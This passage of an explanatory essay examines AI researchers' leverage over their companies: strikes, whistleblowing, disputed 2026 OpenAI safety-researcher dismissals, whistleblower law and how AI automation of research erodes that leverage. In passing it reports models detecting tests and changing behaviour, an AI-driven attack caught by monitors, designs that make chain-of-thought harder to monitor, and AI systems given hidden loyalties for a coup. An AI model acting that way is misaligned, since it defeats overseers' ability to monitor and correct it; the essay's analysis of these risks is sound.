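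That threat weakens if researchers at every leading company strike together, because no rival pulls ahead and each employer has less reason to settle quickly. But the strike itself would slow development for as long as it lasted.

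## Inside knowledge, whistleblowing and dismissal

Even researchers who would never strike have information that outsiders want, such as how a model behaved in tests, which warnings managers ignored and how much computing power safety work received. A regulator or journalist can rarely check these things alone and may have to rely on one employee's account. Her influence then doesn't depend on how hard she is to replace, because what she tells Congress could hurt the company even if it filled her job within a week.

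### How the knowledge gets used

Managers usually hear a warning first, which keeps the company's secrets safe and lets them fix the problem quietly, but they can also ignore it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, citing the New York Times, recount such a case. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the attack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay supports the employees' view that closer monitoring was worth having, though it doesn't prove that earlier monitoring would have stopped the attack.

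Publication lets other experts check a claim. In 2025, before either joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper on the "chain of thought", the notes that many models write while working on a problem. Researchers can read these notes for signs of planned misbehavior. The paper argued for preserving this ability, and its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times. The paper did not bind the companies, but staff at all four could now cite an argument their own leaders had endorsed.

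Outside evaluators need help from insiders even after a company lets them in. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material to review that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgment significantly worse than a person's. An employee who knows which records matter can save such a team days of searching.

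Former employees can also testify. William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Lying to Congress is a crime, so listeners have more reason to believe testimony than an online post. An employee who gives internal documents to an official or a reporter makes her claim easier to check, but she could lose her job and perhaps be sued.

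### Why people believe a warning that costs something

Suppose outsiders think that one new model in ten is seriously dangerous. If insiders had nothing to lose by giving warnings, they might give them for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones, because some insiders are mistaken or angry with their boss. Out of 1,000 models, that makes 90 correct warnings and 270 false alarms, so only 25% of warnings are correct.

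Now suppose each warning costs the speaker $2 million. Insiders might then warn about only 30% of the 100 dangerous models and 1% of the 900 safe ones, which gives 30 correct warnings and 9 false alarms. About 77% of warnings would be correct.

Having to give up more to speak out also silences some insiders. They now say nothing about 70 of the 100 dangerous models, up from 10. Legal protection brings back many of the lost warnings but also some of the false alarms, so it works best when warnings go to an investigator who can demand documents and interview staff. That investigator doesn't have to judge a claim by what the speaker gave up.

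A speaker's sacrifice is evidence that she is sincere, but she can still be wrong. Listeners should also consider anything she gains, such as publicity or a job with a sympathetic employer.

### Keeping knowledge inside

Technology companies routinely make staff sign confidentiality agreements, and they can also limit who learns a secret. Fewer people can then leak it, but a researcher who sees only part of a project may miss a danger or imagine one. A dismissed employee can describe only what she saw before she left, and in AI that can be out of date within months. Oppenheimer was similarly cut off from new classified information when he lost his security clearance in 1954.

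Timnit Gebru's employment at Google ended in December 2020 after a dispute over the approval of a paper. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the biases in their training data and their ability to produce fluent text without understanding it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's efforts on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited her email to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

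Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru's team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files outside the company.

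Google could not suppress the paper, which drew mostly on public research. It came out in March 2021 and probably became far better known than it would have otherwise. But Google had removed both leaders of a team that examined its products from inside the company, and publishing a paper could not replace their access. Gebru's conditional offer to leave had also given Google an easy way to end the argument.

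### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had promised this. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Unlike vesting, which penalises people for leaving early, these terms could penalise them for speaking out years after they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox then published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.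 Vox followed up with company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

Publicity probably explains most of this reversal, because Kokotajlo's refusal alone had not changed the policy. OpenAI also lost little by dropping the terms, which were hard to defend to the people it wanted to hire. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money made him an unusually credible witness, though he kept the money in the end.

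Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 current and former employees who in June 2024 asked AI companies to stop banning criticism over risks. In their letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism, though they accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Their most demanding request was that companies not punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, which would leave staff to judge when those channels had failed.

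### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misbehaviour and was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough.

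The dispute involved the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, which makes modest use of the looped layers that Scott Alexander wanted researchers to refuse to build. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, and cost less to run. But OpenAI's own documentation reported a substantial fall in how well people could monitor Astra's chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

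On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra's design. Pachocki called the article "confused", but within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Balesni says investigators identified Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

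Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. By his account, posted on X and reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He had written to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, and he considers disappearing messages a basic security practice. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

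Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had removed company secrets from his proposal for an industry agreement before sharing it with Greenblatt, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. He had also talked about it with a board member and a senior executive. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

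Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting. In a post on X quoted by Financial Express, she wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove the access but it had not, and that her phone showed both inboxes together. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

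Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, to stop making its models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on such contact. They said they had no motive to leak, because the article in The Information had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

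OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also broadly endorsed the letter's requests. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have endorsed them whether or not it meant to carry them out, because agreeing had no downside.

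### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so the one reason Wang reports is at best incomplete. Rumours also circulated inside the company about the sharing of a board-level memo, but the three say nobody ever raised it with them.

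There is some evidence that the dismissals were retaliation and some that they were a response to a real breach. The three had challenged OpenAI over a commercially valuable design and over access for outsiders, they lost their jobs on the same day, and each reports a different or vague explanation. But OpenAI was investigating a possible leak of one of its most valuable secrets, and no one can confirm what the disappearing messages contained. The company had also tolerated a good deal of open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he could say so, and nearly 400 employees had signed the July letter on pacing. A real breach and impatience with awkward colleagues could both have played a part. The denials are little help, because each side would probably deny wrongdoing whether or not it was guilty.

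Earlier dismissals make it harder to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had already received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Neither case establishes what happened in October, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

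Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. thezvi noticed that people at OpenAI were not commenting on the case at all. Their silence fits Korbak's account, but they may also be silent because they know the company's reasons or because a lawyer advised it.

On 29 October the twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The three had feared that OpenAI would abandon METR. It did not, but under its agreements of 16 November it kept control over much of the evaluators' contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantial conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be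 enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would still have good reason to avoid the evaluators.

That same week California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A court could order OpenAI to hand over records of what staff told managers about those incidents, though perhaps not its file on the three researchers.

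### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI. The table compares it with New York's general whistleblower law, the EU's rules and the main federal bill, which Congress had not passed by November.

| Law | People it protects | Disclosures that count | Who may receive them | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
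| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees and many individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, and punitive damages in the worst cases |
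| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act, and acts that defeat their purpose | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

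Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. The law's rule on proof helps employees more. If a researcher shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates on the reports they make.

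A separate California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to managers or the government. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of this kind, and they name New York as the exception. But Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, workers can get protection for reporting a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

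No federal law covers AI safety warnings in general. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about dangers that are not illegal, but only for government employees. Employees of publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill that would give people six years to bring a claim. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

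The Great American AI Act, a draft from two House members, also contains whistleblower protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the draft would override state rules on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, whether California's researchers kept SB 53's protections in addition to the federal ones would depend on the final wording.

### A danger that breaks no law

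Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco concludes that her company's next model does so much hidden reasoning that the company's monitors would miss a planned cyberattack. No law forbids the design. Under SB 53 she can tell her manager or the attorney general if she reasonably believes that it creates a specific danger of catastrophe. The company might reply that making misbehaviour harder to notice is not itself a specific danger, and nobody knows yet how a court would decide. If her job is to improve models and she has no responsibility for safety incidents, this part of SB 53 does not cover her.

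She has a stronger case if the design contradicts the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so she would be reporting a breach of the law and would not need to show that a catastrophe was likely. The company could weaken her case by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

In New York, she would still need to identify a specific danger, but she would not have to be a safety researcher or predict 50 deaths. In the EU, the same design might be unlawful, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful models. Under the directive, she could also go public if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger was imminent or obvious. The EU rules would help an employee in Paris or Munich much more than one in San Francisco. The rule for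 listed companies would probably help neither, because a company that has already told investors its models may misbehave has not obviously deceived them.

None of the American laws in the table lets her take the same concern to METR, a journalist or a friend at a rival company. Labour law may protect her if she and her colleagues protest together about their own working conditions, but the danger in this case is to the public. A federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

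Even if OpenAI fired the three researchers for the reasons they suspect, California's law would also more readily protect what they told their managers than what they told Greenblatt.

### The case for secrecy, and ways around it

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this knowledge secret. A foreign government that stole a frontier model could use it for cyberattacks without the safeguards its developer had added. Spying is a plausible threat. Police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms only weeks before news of the firings, The Free Press Journal reports. Keeping trade secrets also matters for safety. If a rival learns how a looped design works, it may copy the design, making an agreement to avoid it harder to reach. Korbak, Balesni and Wang made a similar point about the leak they deny.

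Leaks also make executives less willing to speak openly to their own staff. Google closed mailing lists after the Maven protest. A safety researcher who hears about a plan only after its approval has lost her best chance to change it. Outside evaluators also need managers to trust them to keep what they learn confidential. These are reasons to control where sensitive information goes, but they don't justify barring employees from telling anyone outside the company that they think a model is dangerous.

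One solution is to choose trustworthy recipients in advance. Anthropic has told employees that they should share information with METR, apart from categories such as model designs, which it considers too likely to leak. This protects staff better than a vague policy because they know the limits before they speak. But a researcher worried about the design itself would need to tell someone else. She could go to a government testing institute with security-cleared staff, if the law protected her for doing so.

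Publication rules can protect secrets while letting readers know what is missing. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it cannot ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions (thezvi quotes the terms). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

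Disputed dismissals need a different safeguard. thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence against the three. The company could still give them written reasons for their dismissal and let a lawyer both sides trust read the whole file. The lawyer could then report, without revealing any model's design, whether the evidence supports those reasons and whether the company had treated other employees the same way.

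## What automated AI research does to the researchers' position

Researchers can withhold their work, or tell others what they saw while doing it, only while companies need people to do the research. AI systems now do part of that research. Several people warned in 2026 that researchers would soon lose their bargaining power, perhaps within a year.

### Warnings that time is short

According to a LessWrong essay from early 2026, AI safety had about twelve months left, and companies would turn from appeasing researchers to enriching shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make them answerable to investors. Models were also learning to do safety research. If a model could do a hypothetical 40% of a junior safety researcher's job, and that share rose by ten points or more a year, threatening to leave would soon give researchers much less leverage.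 By the essay's guess, safety researchers might stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months.

The paper was right about the share sale at Anthropic, which listed in November. Its prediction about safety researchers is harder to reconcile with its claim that machines cannot fully take over their work. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so people have to keep checking them. If so, companies that care about these checks will still need some safety researchers, and other companies never needed them much.

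Scott Alexander ended his post on organising by warning that self-improving AI could start to make AI company staff obsolete as soon as 2027, and that they might never have this much leverage again.

Axios reports that some AI researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems automate more of their work. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that even very well-paid engineers often ask what they would do if their luck changed. Researchers with this worry may use their leverage to get more money now, leaving them less leverage to influence policy.

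Researchers may also speed up the change themselves. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems play a growing part in building their successors. A researcher who does this work keeps her whole salary but shares any resulting loss of bargaining power with everyone in her field.

### Whether safety researchers had leverage to lose

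Commenters on the LessWrong essay objected that safety researchers had never had any leverage of their own. On this view, companies fund safety research mainly to please their best capabilities researchers, many of whom care about safety. Safety researchers would then keep their influence until machines can do those colleagues' jobs, almost regardless of when machines can do safety research. The essay conceded part of this in a footnote.

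The objection fits what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which couldn't get the computing power it was promised and fared worse once Ilya Sutskever stopped working. But the objection is overstated, because companies need some safety research to make models follow instructions, and a safety researcher can testify to Congress without a capabilities researcher's permission.

If most of safety researchers' leverage comes from others, automating their work first may do them little harm and could help each of them get more done. There is a little evidence that companies use AI for safety work as well as for capabilities. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in one week of July 2026 Anthropic gave safety about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. One week at one company doesn't establish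 a trend, and some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

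By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and reached AL5 in none of it. At AL5, it would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Somebody still gives Claude the task, so it "leads" in a narrower sense than a research director does. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't check.

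OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own count, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August. That count includes time agents spend on dead ends, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

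Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the AI agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, so the true share could be higher or lower. People also set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, but plans tend to be short, so this may understate the agents' role in planning.

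OpenAI's agents have already replaced some human help. Staff say the agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments have had fewer visitors, and one team has stopped holding them. Some engineers at OpenAI seem to be losing the kind of power that Crozier's maintenance workers had.

### What outsiders found

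The most independent test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which now has evaluators inside Anthropic, spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share was.

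Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, and such tasks may be easier to automate than choosing a research direction.

How staff used AI matters more for their bargaining position than exactly how fast the work went. They mostly used it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

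Anthropic supplied METR's data and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR was at least willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

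Staff give much higher estimates of how much AI has sped up their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Similar doubts apply to other surveys. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said AI had tripled their speed but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

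### The hundred researchers get machines

How much influence researchers gain by threatening to leave depends on what would happen if the company lost them. None of the published figures measures this, including METR's, which measure the effect of adding AI systems.

The hypothetical company with 100 researchers had a value of 10 times the square root of the number at work, and it should have accepted outside testing only if more than 19 of them were ready to leave. In this version, the company also has machines that do as much work as m researchers, and testing still costs 10% of its value, which is now larger.

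If the machines are perfect substitutes for people, they keep working when people leave. The company is worth 10√(100 + m) with everyone present and 10√(100 + m − k) after k people leave. As before, it loses 10% of its value when it loses 19% of its total work. So it gives in only if more than 0.19 × (100 + m) people would leave, which is 38 when m is 100 and 95 when m is 400. Once m passes about 426, the company would still refuse even if all 100 researchers left.

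Suppose instead that every machine needs a person to direct it, and that the researchers share the machines equally. When one researcher leaves, her machines stop too. Nineteen departures then remove 19% of the work however many machines there are, so the threshold stays at 19, but those departures stop more work as machines are added.

The table adds a case in which the company keeps half of a departing researcher's machines working, perhaps by giving them to her manager.

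| Machine work (m) | Departures to exceed if all machines keep working | If half of the leavers' machines keep working | If none of them do | Cost of the concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 95 | 31 | 19 | 22.4 |
| 900 | No walkout is enough | 34 | 19 | 31.6 |

In the half-working case, the number never rises above 38, even with a million machines. Researchers should therefore worry less about how many agents their company runs than about how many of those agents would keep doing useful work without the researchers.

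The number of agents is a poor guide to the threshold. If each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays were worth a human workday, m would be 310, and the threshold could still be anywhere from 19 to 77, depending on how much direction the agents need.

Staff might still win cheap concessions after they had lost the power to win expensive ones. A delay costs more as the company's products become more valuable, but the fee for outside testers might not change. If testing still cost only 10 when m was 400, the company should agree if more than 43 people would leave, even if the machines were perfect substitutes. If the machines all needed direction, more than 8 departures would be enough.

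### Which case fits the evidence

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that agents still depend heavily on people. An Anthropic study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of staff's interactive sessions with AI devoted to setting up and supervising AI systems also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

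Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company considers this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If agents do 80% of a project ten times faster, the project takes 28% as long as before, and the part that people still do takes up more than 70% of that time. The people who do that part become more important until a machine can do it too.

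But these observations come from ordinary working days. During a walkout, managers could direct some of the waiting agents, much as supervisors kept aircraft flying during the 1981 controllers' strike. Managers at Anthropic already make twice as many code changes as before. Agents also look much more like substitutes for beginners, whose share of the company's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. A company could learn more by measuring how much useful research its agents finish while staff are on holiday.

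Nobody knows how long the agents will need direction. thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

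The change could be sudden. If a new model no longer needed direction, the threshold for the company in the example with 400 machine researchers would rise from 19 to 95 without the company adding any machines. Its staff might have more leverage than ever while each directed a growing number of agents, then lose most of it within months. A warning that assumed a steady decline could overstate how much time they had.

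### Leverage in fewer hands

Before that happens, leverage may move to the few people who decide what the agents do. Suppose ten of the 100 researchers at the company with 400 machine researchers each direct a tenth of its work. If two of them left, the company would lose 23.6, slightly more than the 22.4 it would lose by testing. Those two could agree on a demand far more easily than 19 people could.

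They are also cheaper to buy off. If each would accept 5 instead of the testing, paying them would save the company 12.4. They are likely to own a lot of stock, and American labour law may exclude them because they count as managers. Some will be executives who already have a say. Their gain would do little for a junior researcher who disagreed with them.

Scarce computing power could weaken the position of everyone who does research. OpenAI says it already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose a company's staff and agents could run 500 experiments a month, but it has chips for only 400. The company could lose a fifth of the capacity its staff and agents provide and still run 400 experiments. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, work on other models used most of the freed hardware, so researchers probably had experiments waiting. When chips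 are this scarce, the executives who allocate them have more power than the people who use them, and cloud companies and chip makers may have more still.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking capital's share of spending on AI research, along with how researchers spend their time. A rising capital share would show that companies were spending more on hardware relative to human labour. It would not show that staff had lost their leverage. Airline pilots, for example, can ground aircraft even though airlines spend far more on aircraft and fuel than on pilots.

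### Staff as a check on their leaders

The loss of staff could matter far beyond testing policy. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that people who try to seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners failed to take over the Soviet government partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

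The paper warns about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. A few leaders might have sole access to systems that are very good at strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks. They might make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, or hide such loyalties in systems that governments and armies later adopt. Doing this secretly is hard when dozens of researchers work on a model, because any of them might notice or refuse. It becomes easier if AI systems do most of the work.

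Anthropic already relies heavily on machines to oversee its own agents. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time. The company says that monitors check every action, and that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Automated monitoring is sensible because reading everything would take far more people, but whoever sets the monitors' rules largely decides what the human reviewers see.

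One objection is that staff have not been a very good check. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him, and most Manhattan Project scientists kept building the bomb after Germany surrendered. But people who won't give up a share sale to support a board might still refuse to help overthrow a government.

Companies could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Such systems might refuse more reliably than a frightened employee, and AI auditors could examine far more records than human ones. However, copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If the plotter instead uses ten copies of a model with a 20% chance of refusing, and they all decide alike, the chance is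 80%. AI is the better safeguard only if developers can make refusal very likely and prevent leaders from secretly training it away.

A company without researchers would still need electricity, chips, customers and permission to operate. These dependencies would restrain its chief executive as long as courts and governments worked normally, but they would offer less protection if he used AI to gain control of the government. He might also lose control of the AI systems, and that risk gives him a reason to hesitate but doesn't make anyone else safer.

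Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies write rules against such uses, let outsiders test models for secret loyalties, and avoid giving a few leaders sole access to the most powerful systems. These measures would spread knowledge and control to people who don't depend on the company for a job.

### Securing gains before scarcity ends

Because of the commitment problem, researchers who expect their leverage to decline have good reason to seek gains that will outlast it. They could try to do this in four main ways.

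| Method | How soon staff could get it | Who could undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Probably years | Legislators | Weak penalties or enforcement |
| Contract | Weeks or months | The company, if it accepts the cost of a breach | Somebody has to sue |
| Outside auditors | Weeks or months | Usually the company, when the agreement ends | Auditors can report but not stop a project |
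| Board rights | Months | Whoever can change the company's founding documents | Directors may lack information or independence |

Laws last longest, but their penalties have to grow with the companies. In the earlier example, the researchers' rule added a penalty of 5 for dropping outside tests. Suppose the company has machines that perfectly substitute for 600 researchers. Testing costs it 26.5, while losing its entire human staff would cost 19.6. Even with the penalty, dropping the tests would cost only 24.6, so the company would do better to drop them. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be nearly 7, or more than 15 if the machines were equal to 900 researchers.

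California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum fine rises with sales.

Staff could get a contract much sooner. The company might promise to allow outside tests and to pay its employees if it didn't. But American courts generally won't enforce a penalty far larger than the loss a breach causes, and a researcher would struggle to show how an untested model had cost her money. A large customer with a similar clause would have its own reason to sue, and could still do so after the researchers had left.

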